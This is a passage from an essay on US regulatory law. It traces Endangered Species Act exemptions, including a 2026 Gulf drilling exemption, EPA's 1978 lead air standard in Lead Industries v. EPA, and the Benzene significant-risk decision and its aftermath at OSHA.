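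Strict enforcement had provoked Congress to intervene twice, although Congress kept the basic prohibition. In December 1979 it also softened section 7 from "do not jeopardize" to "is not likely to jeopardize". In Maine Lobstermen's Association v. NMFS, the D.C. Circuit later relied on the word "likely" to reject worst-case assumptions. By 2017 there had been only six applications for exemptions, of which the committee had granted two. Most disputes never reach the committee, because the wildlife agencies can usually suggest a change that allows the project to go ahead, and the threat of an injunction gives the other agency a reason to accept it. An absolute rule is likely to create pressure for exceptions once it stops something expensive. A narrow exception with tests published in advance would probably do less damage than a rider.

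### The Gulf exemption of 2026

The 1978 amendments also included an exception with no published tests. If the Secretary of Defense finds an exemption necessary for national security, the committee "shall grant" it "[n]otwithstanding any other provision" of the Act. This reversed a choice Congress had made in 1973. Representative Dingell, who managed the original bill in the House, had explained that the bill would force the Secretary of Defense to stop Air Force bombing practice from threatening whooping cranes.

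No Secretary of Defense used the power until March 2026. The dispute began with a May 2025 opinion from the National Marine Fisheries Service, one of the two agencies that advise on section 7. It concluded that oil and gas activity in the Gulf of Mexico was likely to jeopardise the Rice's whale, mainly because ships would hit the animals. E&E News' *Trump Cabinet exempts Gulf drilling from species protections* reported that an estimated 51 remained. The opinion also proposed an alternative that used technology to avoid collisions. Under the ordinary tests, a workable alternative would have ruled out an exemption.

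The Congressional Research Service's *ESA “God Squad” Exemption for Gulf Oil and Gas Activities* (2026) reports that environmental groups sued because they thought the opinion understated the danger, while Louisiana and industry groups sued because they thought it overstated it. The Secretary of Defense then found that a court might strike down the opinion, disrupting production and harming national security. On 31 March the committee met for the first time since 1992 and voted unanimously for an exemption. Its order, published in the Federal Register as *Endangered Species Committee* (2026), concludes that the usual application process and tests did not apply. The exemption covers all federal oil and gas exploration, development and production in the Gulf for as long as those activities last, though the order keeps the protective measures already built into them.

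Environmental groups challenged the exemption in court. A complaint published by Earthjustice, an environmental law organisation, objected that the Secretary had shown only that a court might rule against drilling in future, not that drilling and the Act were in irreconcilable conflict. Reading the statute literally, as the Court did in Hill, helps the government here, because "shall grant" is as absolute as "insure". The challengers can answer that the committee's duty depends on a finding that the exemption is "necessary", and that a court can review whether that finding has a rational basis. The Congressional Research Service (2026) considered it unclear whether the full exemption process still applies when the Secretary makes such a finding.

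The exemption soon affected other litigation. In June, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss Plaintiff’s Amended Complaint* (2026) asked a trial court to dismiss one of the challenges, arguing that only appeals courts could hear it. Farah's *Court dismisses lawsuit over Gulf oil and gas analysis* (2026) reported that in the same month a federal judge dismissed a suit over the 2025 opinion because the exemption had made it moot.

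### Which actions section 7 still covers

Courts have also narrowed the prohibition, mostly by limiting which actions it covers. In National Association of Home Builders v. Defenders of Wildlife (2007), the Supreme Court considered a Clean Water Act provision under which EPA "shall approve" a state's request to run its own permit programme if the state meets nine criteria, none of which concerns endangered species. Arizona qualified, but wildlife officials feared that species would lose protection because state permits do not require consultation under section 7.

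Five justices held that section 7 applies only where an agency has discretion, as a 1986 regulation provided. Once Arizona met the criteria, EPA had no choice, so it could not refuse in order to protect species. Justice Alito distinguished Hill on the ground that Congress had never ordered TVA to finish the dam. The four dissenters thought Hill had already settled that section 7 has no unwritten exceptions. The majority deferred to the agencies' regulation. The Court abandoned that kind of deference in 2024 but left in force earlier holdings that relied on it.

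Within those limits, the word "insure" still matters. In March 2026 a federal judge in California struck down a rule that counted a project's effects only if they were "reasonably certain to occur". The judge held that an agency cannot "insure" against likely harm if it ignores everything short of reasonable certainty. The practical gain was limited because the judge restored an older rule that uses the same phrase for indirect effects.

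The most recent appellate ruling concerned causation. EPA's secondary air standards protect wildlife, crops and other parts of public welfare. In 2024 the agency reviewed those for sulphur oxides, nitrogen oxides and particles, and tightened only the sulphur oxides standard. The Center for Biological Diversity, an environmental group, argued that EPA should first have consulted the wildlife agencies, because acid rain and polluted air were harming protected species such as whooping cranes and salamanders.

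The D.C. Circuit rejected the challenge in *Center for Biological Diversity v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2026) on 25 August. EPA had set the new sulphur standard at an annual average of 10 parts per billion, but an existing health standard already kept pollution below that. The highest annual average among areas that met the health standard was 3.61 parts per billion. The new standard would therefore change nothing, nor would keeping the other two standards as they were. Chief Judge Srinivasan assumed for argument's sake that the pollution was harming wildlife, but reasoned that the harm would have happened without the rule, so the rule had not caused it. Judge Henderson agreed, and would also have held that keeping an old standard is not an "action", a question the majority left open.

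The decision leaves EPA with an odd incentive. Any possible effect on a protected species, even a beneficial one, triggers the duty to consult, so a standard strict enough to clean the air could require consultation, while one too weak to change anything does not. *Trump admin wins defense of Biden-era EPA air rule* (Guillén, 2026) reported that the Center's lawyer, Ryan Maher, saw "one huge silver lining" in the ruling, which he read as confirming that EPA must consider endangered species when it adopts national air standards. That may help environmental groups challenge a future rule that changes pollution levels, but it gives them little help against a decision to leave an inadequate standard in place.

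## 1980: Lead Industries v. EPA and the adequate margin of safety

Two years after *Hill*, the D.C. Circuit had to decide whether cost could limit another strict environmental duty. In 1978 EPA had set a national air quality standard for lead of 1.5 micrograms per cubic metre of air (µg/m³), which included the margin of safety required by the Clean Air Act. The Lead Industries Association, a trade group, and St. Joe Minerals, a lead company, sued, arguing that the limit was stricter than the Act allowed. Chief Judge Wright, who had also written the majority opinion in *Ethyl*, upheld the standard for a three-judge panel in *Lead Industries Ass'n v. EPA* (1980).

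EPA had not wanted to set this standard. Oren, in *When Must EPA Set Ambient Air Quality Standards?*, recounts how David Schoenbrod, a lawyer at the Natural Resources Defense Council, wrote the agency a series of letters pressing for one. Limits on lead in petrol did not cover smelters, but state plans for meeting an air quality standard could include controls that industry thought infeasible. EPA's head, Russell Train, doubted that a standard would work when people absorb lead from so many sources. The Council sued. EPA conceded that lead met the factual conditions for listing as a pollutant, and in 1976 two courts held that the agency therefore had to list it, and so had to set a standard. Oren thinks the courts misread the Act.

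### How EPA reached 1.5

EPA first had to publish a "criteria document" summarizing the science. Its first draft was so weak that a panel of outside scientists voted four to three to recommend an entirely new one. The final version, published in December 1977, estimated the blood lead levels that cause various effects. The figures below are for children, in micrograms per decilitre of blood (µg/dl).

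| Effect | Level at which it begins |
|---|---|
| Raised erythrocyte protoporphyrin (EP), an early sign of interference with red blood cells | 15–20 |
| Anaemia | about 40 |
| Subtle damage to the nervous system, affecting thought and behaviour | 50–60 |
| Severe brain disease, which can be fatal | 80–100 |

The main scientific dispute was over the first of these effects. The body makes heme, the part of the blood that carries oxygen, by adding iron to a substance called protoporphyrin. Lead interferes with that step, so protoporphyrin without iron builds up in the red blood cells. A laboratory test can detect the build-up, but the child usually has no symptoms.

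EPA designed the standard around children aged one to five. Lead affects them at lower levels than it affects adults, and they swallow more of it because they put their hands and other things in their mouths. EPA decided that 30 µg/dl was the highest safe blood lead level for an individual child, and that 99.5% of young children should stay below it. Children who breathe the same air have different amounts of lead in their blood, so the average had to be well below 30 µg/dl.

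To find that average, EPA relied on evidence that blood lead follows a lognormal distribution, meaning that the logarithms of the levels form a bell curve. It used a geometric standard deviation of 1.3, so each standard deviation above the middle of the curve multiplies a child's level by 1.3. On a bell curve, 99.5% of cases fall below 2.58 standard deviations above the middle, which here is about 1.97 times the average (1.3 to the power of 2.58). Dividing 30 by 1.97 gives an average of about 15.

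EPA attributed 12 of those 15 µg/dl to food, dust and other sources besides air, which left 3 for air. It estimated that each 1 µg/m³ of lead in the air adds 2 µg/dl to a child's blood. Dividing 3 by 2 gave the limit of 1.5 µg/m³.

Other sources used up most of the allowance, so a small change in one of EPA's assumptions could greatly change the limit. The next table changes one assumption at a time and otherwise follows EPA's method, rounding the target average to a whole number.

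| Assumption | Target average (µg/dl) | Resulting limit (µg/m³) |
|---|---|---|
| EPA's own figures | 15 | 1.5 |
| Highest safe level is 35, not 30 | 18 | 3.0 |
| Highest safe level is 40, not 30 | 20 | 4.0 |
| 99% of children protected, not 99.5% | 16 | 2.0 |
| 99.9% of children protected, not 99.5% | 13 | 0.5 |
| Other sources contribute 13, not 12 | 15 | 1.0 |
| Air adds 1.3 per µg/m³, not 2 | 15 | 2.3 |

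Much of the industry wanted an air lead limit of 5 µg/m³ and argued that no harm occurred at blood lead levels below 40 µg/dl. The choice between 30 and 40 µg/dl therefore accounted for most of the disagreement. Nobody seriously questioned EPA's figure of 12 µg/dl for blood lead from sources other than air, although EPA admitted that it was only a theoretical national average.

### The same number by a different route

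EPA had also proposed 1.5 µg/m³ in December 1977, but for different reasons. It had treated any rise in EP as harmful and set the target average at 15 µg/dl, the lowest blood lead level at which researchers had found a rise. Industry experts objected that a slight rise was a biological change with no effect on health. EPA accepted that this doubt was legitimate, and in the final rule it treated the rise as harmful only at blood lead levels of 30 µg/dl or more.

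On its own, that concession would have greatly loosened the standard, because an average blood lead level of 30 would have allowed 9 µg/m³ of lead in the air. But EPA also stopped applying the level to the average child and began applying it to all but the most affected 0.5% of children. Those most affected children have about twice the average amount of lead in their blood, so the second change cancelled out the first.

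The Association suspected that EPA had wanted 1.5 all along. It pointed out that EPA had earlier worried that the lognormal method might be overprotective. Wright replied that the Association and its experts had recommended the same method and used it to calculate their own alternative. EPA's earlier worry had also been about combining the method with the very cautious level of 15, which it had since abandoned. This was a good answer to the charge that EPA had picked a statistical method to get the result it wanted. EPA might still have preferred 30 to 35 because 30 led back to 1.5, but the court was reviewing only the reasons EPA gave.

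The Association also wanted the court to set aside the standard because David Hawkins, the official who supervised it, had been a lawyer at the Natural Resources Defense Council. Hawkins had publicly argued that EPA must list lead, but had not said what the limit should be. Wright held that an official who helps to make a general rule is disqualified only by clear and convincing evidence of "an unalterably closed mind". He reasoned that agencies exist to carry out particular programmes, so the people who run them will have views about policy. Under a looser test, industry could have challenged many officials simply for supporting the precaution that Congress had ordered.

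### How much caution went into the standard

EPA was cautious in choosing 30 µg/dl. It relied on a disputed "subclinical" effect, one that tests detect before a patient has symptoms, and 30 was 10 µg/dl below the level for anaemia and 20 below the level for nerve damage. EPA was also cautious in deciding to protect 99.5% of young children, partly to cover groups at especially high risk. The standard still left some risk. If all of the roughly 20 million children under five had breathed air at the limit, about 100,000 would have had more than 30 µg/dl in their blood.

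Industry complained that EPA had added several margins of safety when the Act allowed only one, counting among them the estimates of 2 for the effect of air and 12 for other sources. EPA said that these estimates were its best reading of the evidence. It had calculated ratios of 1.7, 1.8 and 1.95 from three studies, only the last of which dealt with children alone, and the criteria document put children at the upper end of a range from 1 to 2 or slightly above it. Rounding up to 2 was therefore at most slightly cautious. The complaint about 12 was weaker, because EPA called that figure a minimum national average and a higher one would have made the standard stricter.

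St. Joe wanted EPA to work in two steps, first finding the level of lead in the air that protects health and then subtracting a margin. EPA said lead's many sources made this impractical, though it used the two-step method for ozone a few months later. Wright held that the Act did not prescribe a method and that the choice was a matter of policy.

St. Joe's approach would at least have made the size of the margin visible. Thompson, writing before the ruling, had criticised EPA's noise guidance for making cautious assumptions at every stage, which made the total allowance hard to see and hard for industry to challenge. The lead standard was easier to examine because EPA published each step. But the standard still had no single figure for the margin, and calculating one would have required agreement on where harm begins.

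### Why cost did not count

St. Joe argued that EPA could not decide whether a margin was "adequate" without considering its cost to industry and whether factories could achieve it. Wright called this argument "totally without merit". This was the first ruling that EPA may not consider cost when it sets the margin of safety.

His main argument was that Congress had expressly told EPA to consider cost and feasibility when setting limits for new factories, but had mentioned only health and welfare in the section of the Act on air quality standards. The Act defines "welfare" to include "effects on economic values", but the court had already interpreted those words to mean the economic damage pollution causes, not the expense of controlling it.

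The Senate committee's 1970 report supported the same conclusion. The committee had discussed whether to base the standards on technical feasibility, but decided that health was more important and expected that some plants might have to close. It intended the margin to protect against hazards not yet identified, and Wright saw nothing in that purpose that would make cost relevant. In 1977 Dow Chemical asked Congress to add "social and economic factors" to the section, a request that would have been pointless if the Act already included them.

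Wright also relied on Hill for the principle that judges should not soften a statute because its results seem unreasonable. He told St. Joe to take any problem of cost to Congress. This was realistic, since Congress had relaxed car emission limits in 1977 and had allowed some smelters up to ten more years to meet sulphur dioxide limits.

When EPA (1978) announced the standard, its Administrator, Douglas Costle, said that some smelters might be unable to meet it for technical or economic reasons. He called major disruption of the industry unacceptable, promised to study each smelter, and said EPA might ask Congress to change the Act. States could also consider cost when choosing how to meet the standard, as long as they met the deadlines. Excluding cost from the standard thus moved the argument about cost to later decisions.

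Cost may also have affected the standard's averaging period. EPA had proposed to average lead readings over one month but chose three, which allows high readings in one month if the other months are lower. According to Wright, EPA made the change to get more reliable data and believed it did not reduce protection. The Environmental Law Reporter said the purpose was to cut costs for industry and the agency.

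The Supreme Court upheld the exclusion of cost in Whitman in 2001.

### Whether an effect must be clearly harmful

The Association made a subtler argument than St. Joe. It said that Congress knew strict standards could be ruinous and had therefore allowed EPA to act only against effects that were "clearly harmful" to health. It did not ask EPA to weigh costs.

The Lead Industries Association's best evidence came from Congress's debates in 1977. A House committee had rejected setting standards at zero, calling it a "no-risk philosophy" that ignored economic and social consequences. Senator Muskie, one of the Act's main drafters, had described the existing standards as "minimal". Wright answered that Congress could decline to demand zero pollution without requiring medical consensus. EPA had not tried to prevent every effect of lead, since it had decided to tolerate raised erythrocyte protoporphyrin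 (EP) at blood lead levels between 15 and 30 µg/dl. A similar phrase in the 1970 Senate report, "minimum standards", meant only that states could adopt stricter ones.

Wright found no source for the word "clearly". The Senate report referred to "an absence of adverse effects", including in people with asthma and other especially sensitive groups. He held that the margin of safety covers effects that research has not yet found and effects "whose medical significance is a matter of disagreement".

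The second half of that definition went further than the sentence in the Senate report, which was about unidentified hazards. Scientists had already measured raised EP carefully, but they disagreed about whether it mattered. Wright's extension is still sensible, because a new hazard often first appears as a measurable change of uncertain importance. If EPA had to ignore such changes until doctors agreed about them, the margin would protect people against unknown dangers but not suspected ones.

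The Association also stressed the word "subclinical". Wright explained that a subclinical effect is one doctors detect by laboratory test instead of physical examination, and that the word does not indicate whether the effect is harmful. The criteria document warned that lead poisoning might kill without earlier clinical symptoms. The federal Center for Disease Control already used raised EP at 30 µg/dl to identify children with too much lead in their bodies, and some of the Association's own experts agreed that this was sound preventive practice.

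A level that is sensible for screening may not be the right basis for a national limit, because a doctor who finds a raised reading can examine the child again before doing anything expensive. But the comparison can also favour a stricter air standard. Wright noted that the Center could arrange treatment for an individual child, whereas EPA could protect children only through the standard.

### Facts and policy judgments

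Wright reviewed EPA's findings of fact, such as the level at which anaemia begins, for substantial evidence in the record. On questions at the "frontiers of scientific knowledge", where EPA had to make a policy judgment, he looked mainly at the agency's reasons.

The rule came from Industrial Union Department v. Hodgson, a 1974 case about workplace asbestos. An agency that bases a choice on facts must find those facts in the evidence. If the evidence is insufficient, the agency "should so state" and explain which considerations persuaded it. It therefore can't present a choice about how cautious to be as a scientific conclusion, but it also doesn't lose in court merely because the evidence leaves the question open.

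The court held that the criteria document gave enough support for EPA's finding about anaemia. Studies reported that haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, began to fall at a blood lead level of about 40 µg/dl. Several industry experts accepted this but disputed whether the fall was harmful and whether it marked the beginning of anaemia. The document described the research on subtle nerve damage as "somewhat limited and controversial", but several well-controlled studies had found an effect, and one of the Association's own experts endorsed the conclusion.

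The choice of 30 is harder to classify because it was partly a finding about what lead does to cells and partly a decision about which changes count as harm. Wright admitted that no "bright line" separates scientific judgments from allowances for safety, and said the test was whether each decision was reasonable in light of the evidence. In a footnote, he repeated the view that the difference between substantial-evidence and arbitrary-and-capricious review is "largely semantic". The distinction between fact and policy therefore affected what EPA had to explain more than which formal test the court applied.

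EPA left a notable gap in its explanation by not saying why an adequate margin below anaemia and nerve damage required 30 rather than, for example, 35, which would have doubled the permitted amount of lead in the air. The Association raised this question, but Wright never really answered it. He held that raised EP was enough to justify 30, and that the extra protection against worse effects was not irrational. EPA also seems to have given no reason for choosing 99.5% over 99% or 99.9%, but some companies had used the same percentage in their calculations and the Association did not contest it. A court that strictly enforced the duty to explain policy choices might have asked EPA to explain both numbers more fully.

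### What the margin-of-safety words added

The ruling on cost would probably have been the same if Congress had told EPA only to set standards that "protect the public health", because it rested mainly on Congress's decision to mention cost elsewhere and omit it from this provision. The word "adequate" gave St. Joe its argument, since it leaves open what makes a margin large enough.

The margin mattered more to the dispute about harm. Wright wrote that the margin-of-safety wording "alone" refuted the claim that EPA could act only against effects known to be clearly harmful. Without it, the Association could have argued more plausibly that a change in blood chemistry is not yet a threat to health. EPA would still have had the phrase "in the judgment of the Administrator", which Wright read as permission to act under uncertainty. But that phrase mainly establishes who decides, without the margin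 requirement's added direction to err on the side of protecting health.

Wright deferred to EPA on the law as well as on the science. He wrote that the court must accept EPA's reading of the Act unless it was "plainly unreasonable", and that he would have accepted its reading of "adverse effects" even if he had disagreed with it. But both of his holdings also had support that did not depend on deference. He had already found the Association's reading inconsistent with the text and purpose of the Act. The cost ruling was the more secure of the two, because he concluded that Congress had forbidden EPA to consider cost, which meant the agency could not have switched to St. Joe's view.

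The court deferred to EPA much more on the scientific findings, declining to choose between the two sides' experts. The same record might have supported a limit of 3 or 4 if EPA had chosen one and explained it. The ruling allowed EPA to be this cautious but did not establish that the Act required a limit as low as 1.5.

### A margin without a method

Thompson called the concept vague largely because there was no objective way to choose a margin. John Middleton, who proposed the idea to the Senate in 1970, had admitted that the margin's size was "always debatable" and that some people favoured a tenth of the lowest level known to cause effects. A National Academy of Sciences panel later suggested at least 50% below the level at which people had become ill. Thompson also quoted a book on risk, which observed that experts setting radiation limits choose a factor of one-tenth but never one-eleventh.

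EPA asked three experts how likely it was that ozone at 0.12 parts per million would lower resistance to infection in a sensitive group. One thought the chance was below 0.5%, another put it above 50%, and the third above 80%. EPA's method combined these answers into an average of 26%, which hid how much the experts disagreed. Even if they had agreed, EPA would still have had to decide how much risk was acceptable.

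EPA set the lead standard more methodically than Thompson's criticism might suggest. It specified which children it wanted to protect, the effect it wanted to prevent and the share of children it wanted to keep safe, and then showed its calculations. Opponents could see which assumptions mattered and challenge them. But EPA could not calculate the figures of 30 and 99.5% and had to choose them, so Thompson was right that judgment remained central.

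Coglianese and Marchant later argued in *Shifting Sands* (2004) that excluding cost made this problem worse. An official who must set a standard somewhere above zero, but may not mention cost, is tempted to claim that the science determined the level. The two law professors were not neutral, since they had filed a brief in Whitman and Marchant had earlier represented the trucking industry in the same litigation. But their criticism identifies a real tension in Lead Industries. The court told EPA to be open about its policy judgments but barred it from considering cost, which an official might honestly have in mind.

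In 1981 the Reagan administration proposed repealing the margin-of-safety requirement, according to the Environmental Law Reporter, but the words are still in the Act. Later research on lead indicated that the margin the industry had called excessive in 1978 was too small. Scientists concluded that even very low levels damage children's nervous systems and reduce their IQ, as Oren notes, and in 2008 EPA cut the limit by 90%, to 0.15 µg/m³.

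## 1980: the Benzene decision and the significant-risk requirement

In *Industrial Union Department, AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), decided days after the D.C. Circuit upheld EPA's lead standard, the Supreme Court struck down OSHA's limit on benzene in workplace air. Five Justices voted against the rule, but no more than four agreed on a reason. Stevens wrote for three Justices, and a fourth, Powell, joined most of the opinion. These four read the OSH Act to require OSHA to find that workers' present exposure poses a significant risk before it limits a toxic substance. Later courts have treated that reading as law.

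### A limit built on a presumption

In 1971 OSHA adopted a benzene limit of 10 parts per million (ppm) from a private standards body. By 1976 its research arm, the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), considered it proven that benzene caused leukaemia. NIOSH then studied two Ohio factories and found at least five times the expected rate of leukaemia among people who had worked there in the 1940s. It first reported, mistakenly, that these workers had breathed no more than 15 ppm. OSHA later accepted that the study did not link leukaemia to exposures below 25 ppm.

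Only one other study provided direct evidence about low levels of exposure. Dow Chemical found three leukaemia deaths among 594 workers, when 0.2 were expected, and the three had apparently never been exposed to more than 2 to 9 ppm of benzene. But they had probably also worked with other suspected carcinogens, and Dow found no leukaemia deaths among workers exposed to much more benzene.

OSHA had a general policy on carcinogens, so it did not need the Dow study. Under that policy, it presumed that any exposure carried some risk unless industry proved a safe level existed, and it then set the limit as low as feasible. When it proposed 1 ppm, it asked for comments on whether that was the lowest feasible limit, but not on whether 10 ppm was dangerous. In the final rule of February 1978, it called the benefits "likely to be appreciable" and said nobody could estimate them. It estimated the costs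 at about $266 million for equipment, up to $205 million in the first year of operation and $34 million a year after that. By its figures, about 35,000 workers would breathe less benzene.

An industry witness, estimating the benefits, had said that existing exposures would cause at most two deaths every six years among about 30,000 workers. Over a 45-year working life, that comes to 15 deaths, or one worker in 2,000. The witness admitted to using "a lousy set of data". OSHA rejected the estimate, with some reason, but did not produce its own.

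### From "safe" to "significant"

Stevens began with the Act's definition of a standard as a rule "reasonably necessary or appropriate to provide safe or healthful employment". He reasoned that if a rule has to be necessary for safety, the Secretary of Labor must first find that the workplace is unsafe. People drive cars and breathe city air without calling either activity unsafe, so "safe" cannot mean free of all risk. He concluded that a workplace is unsafe only if it exposes workers to a significant risk of harm.

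Stevens concluded that the significant-risk requirement also applied to the Act's clause on toxic materials, which aims to ensure that "no employee will suffer material impairment of health". The clause directs the Secretary to choose the most protective "standard", and Stevens read this as the most protective of the rules that already meet the Act's definition of a standard. He also pointed out that OSHA must find a "grave danger" before it issues a temporary emergency standard, and thought it would be odd for Congress to require a finding for temporary rules but none for permanent ones.

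Stevens was worried about where OSHA's policy would lead. NIOSH had listed 2,415 possible workplace carcinogens, and the policy would have let OSHA make industry cut exposure to any proven carcinogen as far as it could bear, however small the risk. Without a "clear mandate" in the Act, Stevens would not assume that Congress had given OSHA "unprecedented power over American industry". He added that a grant that broad might be unconstitutional.

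OSHA's own rule was inconsistent with the view that the agency had to remove every cancer risk it feasibly could. The rule excused employers from monitoring and medical examinations where benzene was below 0.5 ppm, largely because the small benefit did not justify the cost.

### How large a risk counts

Only three Justices supported the part of the opinion about proof, because Powell did not join it. In that part, Stevens put the burden on OSHA to show that long-term exposure to 10 ppm "more likely than not" presented a significant risk. For example, he wrote, a one-in-a-billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water is clearly not significant, but a reasonable person might well consider the risk significant if the odds are one in a thousand that regularly inhaling petrol vapour containing 2% benzene will be fatal.

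The risks in these examples differ by a factor of a million, but one is for a single drink and the other is for regular exposure. Someone who drinks five glasses of water a day for 70 years takes about 128,000 drinks. At a risk of one in a billion per drink, the total is roughly one in 8,000. The lifetime risks may therefore differ only about eightfold, and the opinion gives little guidance on risks in between. Stevens left the choice of where to draw the line mainly to OSHA and agreed that it was largely a matter of policy.

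Justice Stevens's plurality opinion did not require OSHA to calculate an exact probability of harm or offer "anything approaching scientific certainty". The agency could use conservative assumptions to interpret the data, erring toward too much protection for workers, as long as reputable scientists supported those assumptions. It could also require monitoring and medical tests below the exposure limit, then use the results to tighten the limit later.

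The words "more likely than not" cause a problem when scientists disagree about whether a danger exists at all. Suppose, with invented figures, that there is a 40% chance that a chemical kills 20 in every 1,000 exposed workers and a 60% chance that it is harmless. The expected toll is 8 deaths per 1,000 workers, eight times the level in the petrol example. On a strict reading, OSHA would still lose because the chemical is probably harmless. An agency could act under the approach in *Ethyl*, which combined the probability of a harm with its severity. OSHA might answer that the risk, taking the uncertainty into account, is 8 in 1,000, and that this is significant. The opinion does not address that argument.

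OSHA lost in 1980 for the simpler reason that it had never cited the statutory definition or found that the risk was significant. It read the law as making the size of the risk irrelevant. Justice Powell thought the case was close and would have let OSHA rely on expert opinion if no known method could reasonably quantify the risk. But he concluded that OSHA had not proved enough, and he would also have required a standard's costs to bear a reasonable relationship to its benefits.

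### Rehnquist's constitutional objection

Rehnquist supplied the fifth vote on a ground that no other Justice adopted. He thought the case raised one of the hardest questions a government can face: whether to disregard the statistical possibility of future deaths because preventing them costs too much. In his view, Congress had to answer that question itself but had left it to the Secretary of Labor.

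The toxics clause protects every employee, but only "to the extent feasible". Rehnquist argued that where nobody knows a safe level, the Secretary cannot tell from those words how far to go. Senators had understood "feasible" in different ways during the debates, he found, so he called the feasibility requirement a "legislative mirage". His strongest example was OSHA's refusal to set a lower limit for industries that might have managed one, on the ground that different limits for different industries would be hard to administer. If "feasible" could cover administrative convenience, he saw no reason why it could not also cover political convenience, which would leave courts no standard for reviewing the decision.

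Rehnquist accepted that Congress may leave details to experts when a subject is too technical, but he thought that choosing between workers' lives and industry's money did not require expertise. He suspected that Congress had avoided the choice because it was divisive. He would have struck down the clause for any substance whose safe level was unknown or unachievable. Until Congress acted, the Secretary would then have had to set a completely safe standard or none at all.

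Marshall, writing for the four dissenters, answered that "feasible" ordinarily means technologically and economically achievable. On that reading, Congress had made the hard choice by putting workers' health ahead of cost until a standard would seriously damage an industry. This is a good answer to the charge that the words are empty, though it leaves the Secretary to judge how much cost an industry can bear.

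### "The plurality's own invention"

Marshall mainly attacked Stevens's plurality opinion. Citing *Hill*, he wrote that judges may not bend a statute to fit their own views of sound policy, and he accused the plurality of doing so to benefit regulated industries.

Congress routinely puts "reasonably necessary or appropriate" into regulatory statutes, and the Court had always read the phrase to require only a reasonable connection between a rule and the statute's purposes. It had never used such a phrase to override a specific command elsewhere in the same law. In the Benzene case, Congress had written a specific and unusually strict clause for toxic materials, but the plurality limited it with a condition drawn from a general definition.

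The drafting history also supported Marshall. The definition was already in the bill when senators complained that the bill would require workplaces without any risk. None of them suggested that the definition prevented this, and they solved the problem by adding a clear feasibility limit and changing "any" impairment to "material" impairment. Marshall concluded that the threshold finding was "the plurality's own invention".

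He also thought the plurality had misdescribed what OSHA did. The agency had heard 95 witnesses over 17 days and compiled more than 50 volumes of evidence. Many experts had testified that no safe level was known and that the danger fell as exposure fell. OSHA did not know how many lives a lower limit would save, but it had good grounds to think the limit would save some.

OSHA also could not wait for better numbers. Leukaemia can take from two to more than twenty years to appear, employers had not measured past exposures adequately, and limits near 10 ppm were recent. Direct evidence about exposures between 1 and 10 ppm would therefore be unavailable for the foreseeable future. Marshall feared that a demand for numbers would either keep OSHA from acting or push it to "deceive the public" with figures too speculative to mean anything. Workers would bear the consequences of scientific uncertainty,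 although Congress had passed the Act to protect them, and they would have to go back to Congress to win the same protection they had won in 1970.

Stevens replied that OSHA had rejected estimates of the risk rather than tried and failed to make them, at least partly because it thought nothing short of absolute safety would do. That is a fair criticism of OSHA's reasoning, but it does not show that the Act required a significant-risk finding. Marshall's reading fit the text better, and Rehnquist too found it hard to accept that the definition was a general check on the toxics clause. The requirement survived even though only four Justices endorsed it, the other five doubted or rejected it, and Marshall predicted that the Court would eventually abandon it.

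### Lead and cotton dust

OSHA's rule on lead in workplace air was an early test of the requirement. The rule cut the limit from 200 to 50 micrograms per cubic metre, and the Lead Industries Association challenged it in the D.C. Circuit. In *United Steelworkers of America v. Marshall*, decided later in 1980, Chief Judge Wright again wrote the opinion, holding that OSHA had shown a significant risk.

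OSHA could not say how many workers would fall ill at each exposure limit. It used a model of how the body absorbs and stores lead to predict workers' blood lead levels, and it had separate evidence about the health effects of those levels. It treated 40 micrograms of lead per 100 grams of blood as the level at which harmful effects without obvious symptoms were likely.

| Lead in blood (micrograms per 100 grams) | Share of workers at the old limit | Share at the new limit |
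|---|---|---|
| Over 60 | 22.4% | 0.5% |
| 50–60 | 32.6% | 5.5% |
| 40–50 | 28.7% | 23.3% |
| All above 40 | 83.7% | 29.3% |

The model depended on debatable assumptions. One was that workers absorb 37% of the first 12.5 micrograms of lead in each cubic metre of air but only 8% of anything above that. Wright accepted the model because OSHA had stated its assumptions openly and answered its critics. He also thought counting expected deaths was better suited to benzene, where the concern was a single fatal disease, than to lead, which does many kinds of subtle damage.

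The Association argued, as it had against EPA, that effects without symptoms were not a "material impairment". The D.C. Circuit held that OSHA could prevent such effects if they were precursors to disease. Kidney damage showed why, since routine tests detect it only after the kidneys have lost two-thirds of their capacity, when it may be too late. Wright even accepted the target of 40 as providing "a reasonable margin of safety", although the OSH Act contains no such phrase. The court upheld most of the rule but told OSHA to reconsider whether some industries could meet it.

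The Benzene decision had left open whether OSHA must also weigh costs against benefits. The U.S. Supreme Court answered in 1981, in a case about cotton dust, which causes a disabling lung disease. The textile industry wanted OSHA to weigh them, but OSHA and the unions replied that Congress had already weighed them in the Act, and the Court agreed. It read "feasible" as "capable of being done", adopting the reading in Marshall's Benzene dissent a year earlier. Once OSHA finds a significant risk, it must therefore reduce that risk as far as industry can technologically and economically manage.

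The Act therefore makes it hard for OSHA to start regulating a substance but requires strict protection once it does. An agency that does not want to act can also use the significant-risk requirement to justify not regulating. According to a Justice Department brief, OSHA declined in 1985 to set exposure limits for cottonseed mills, citing insufficient evidence of a significant risk, though every medical expert agreed that the dust was more than a nuisance and recommended medical surveillance of the workers.

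### Benzene again, then 428 substances at once

OSHA's new rule, *Benzene* (1987), set the same 1 ppm limit that the Court had struck down, with a ceiling of 5 ppm for short exposures. This time OSHA had more data and an estimate of the risk. According to The Synergist's *More lessons from early warnings* (2016), the agency predicted 10 deaths per 1,000 workers even at 1 ppm, and set the limit no lower because of feasibility. That risk is ten times the one in the petrol illustration. If risk rises in proportion to exposure, the old limit would have meant about 100 deaths per 1,000.

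The limit stood, and Marshall had been too pessimistic about whether OSHA could ever produce a usable estimate of the risk. But workers remained exposed during the delay. *Quantitative assessment of lives lost due to delay in the regulation* estimated that between 1978 and 1987 about 9,600 workers were exposed to between 1 and 10 ppm of benzene, and another 370 to more than 10 ppm, which was already illegal.

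Producing such estimates one substance at a time was slow. By 1988 OSHA had issued health standards for only 24 substances. In 1989 it tried to cover 428 in a single rule, relying heavily on limits recommended by an association of industrial hygienists. Covering that many at its earlier pace would have taken about 300 years. The rule lowered 212 existing limits, set 164 new ones and left 52 unchanged. OSHA estimated that it would prevent 683 deaths and 55,000 illnesses a year.

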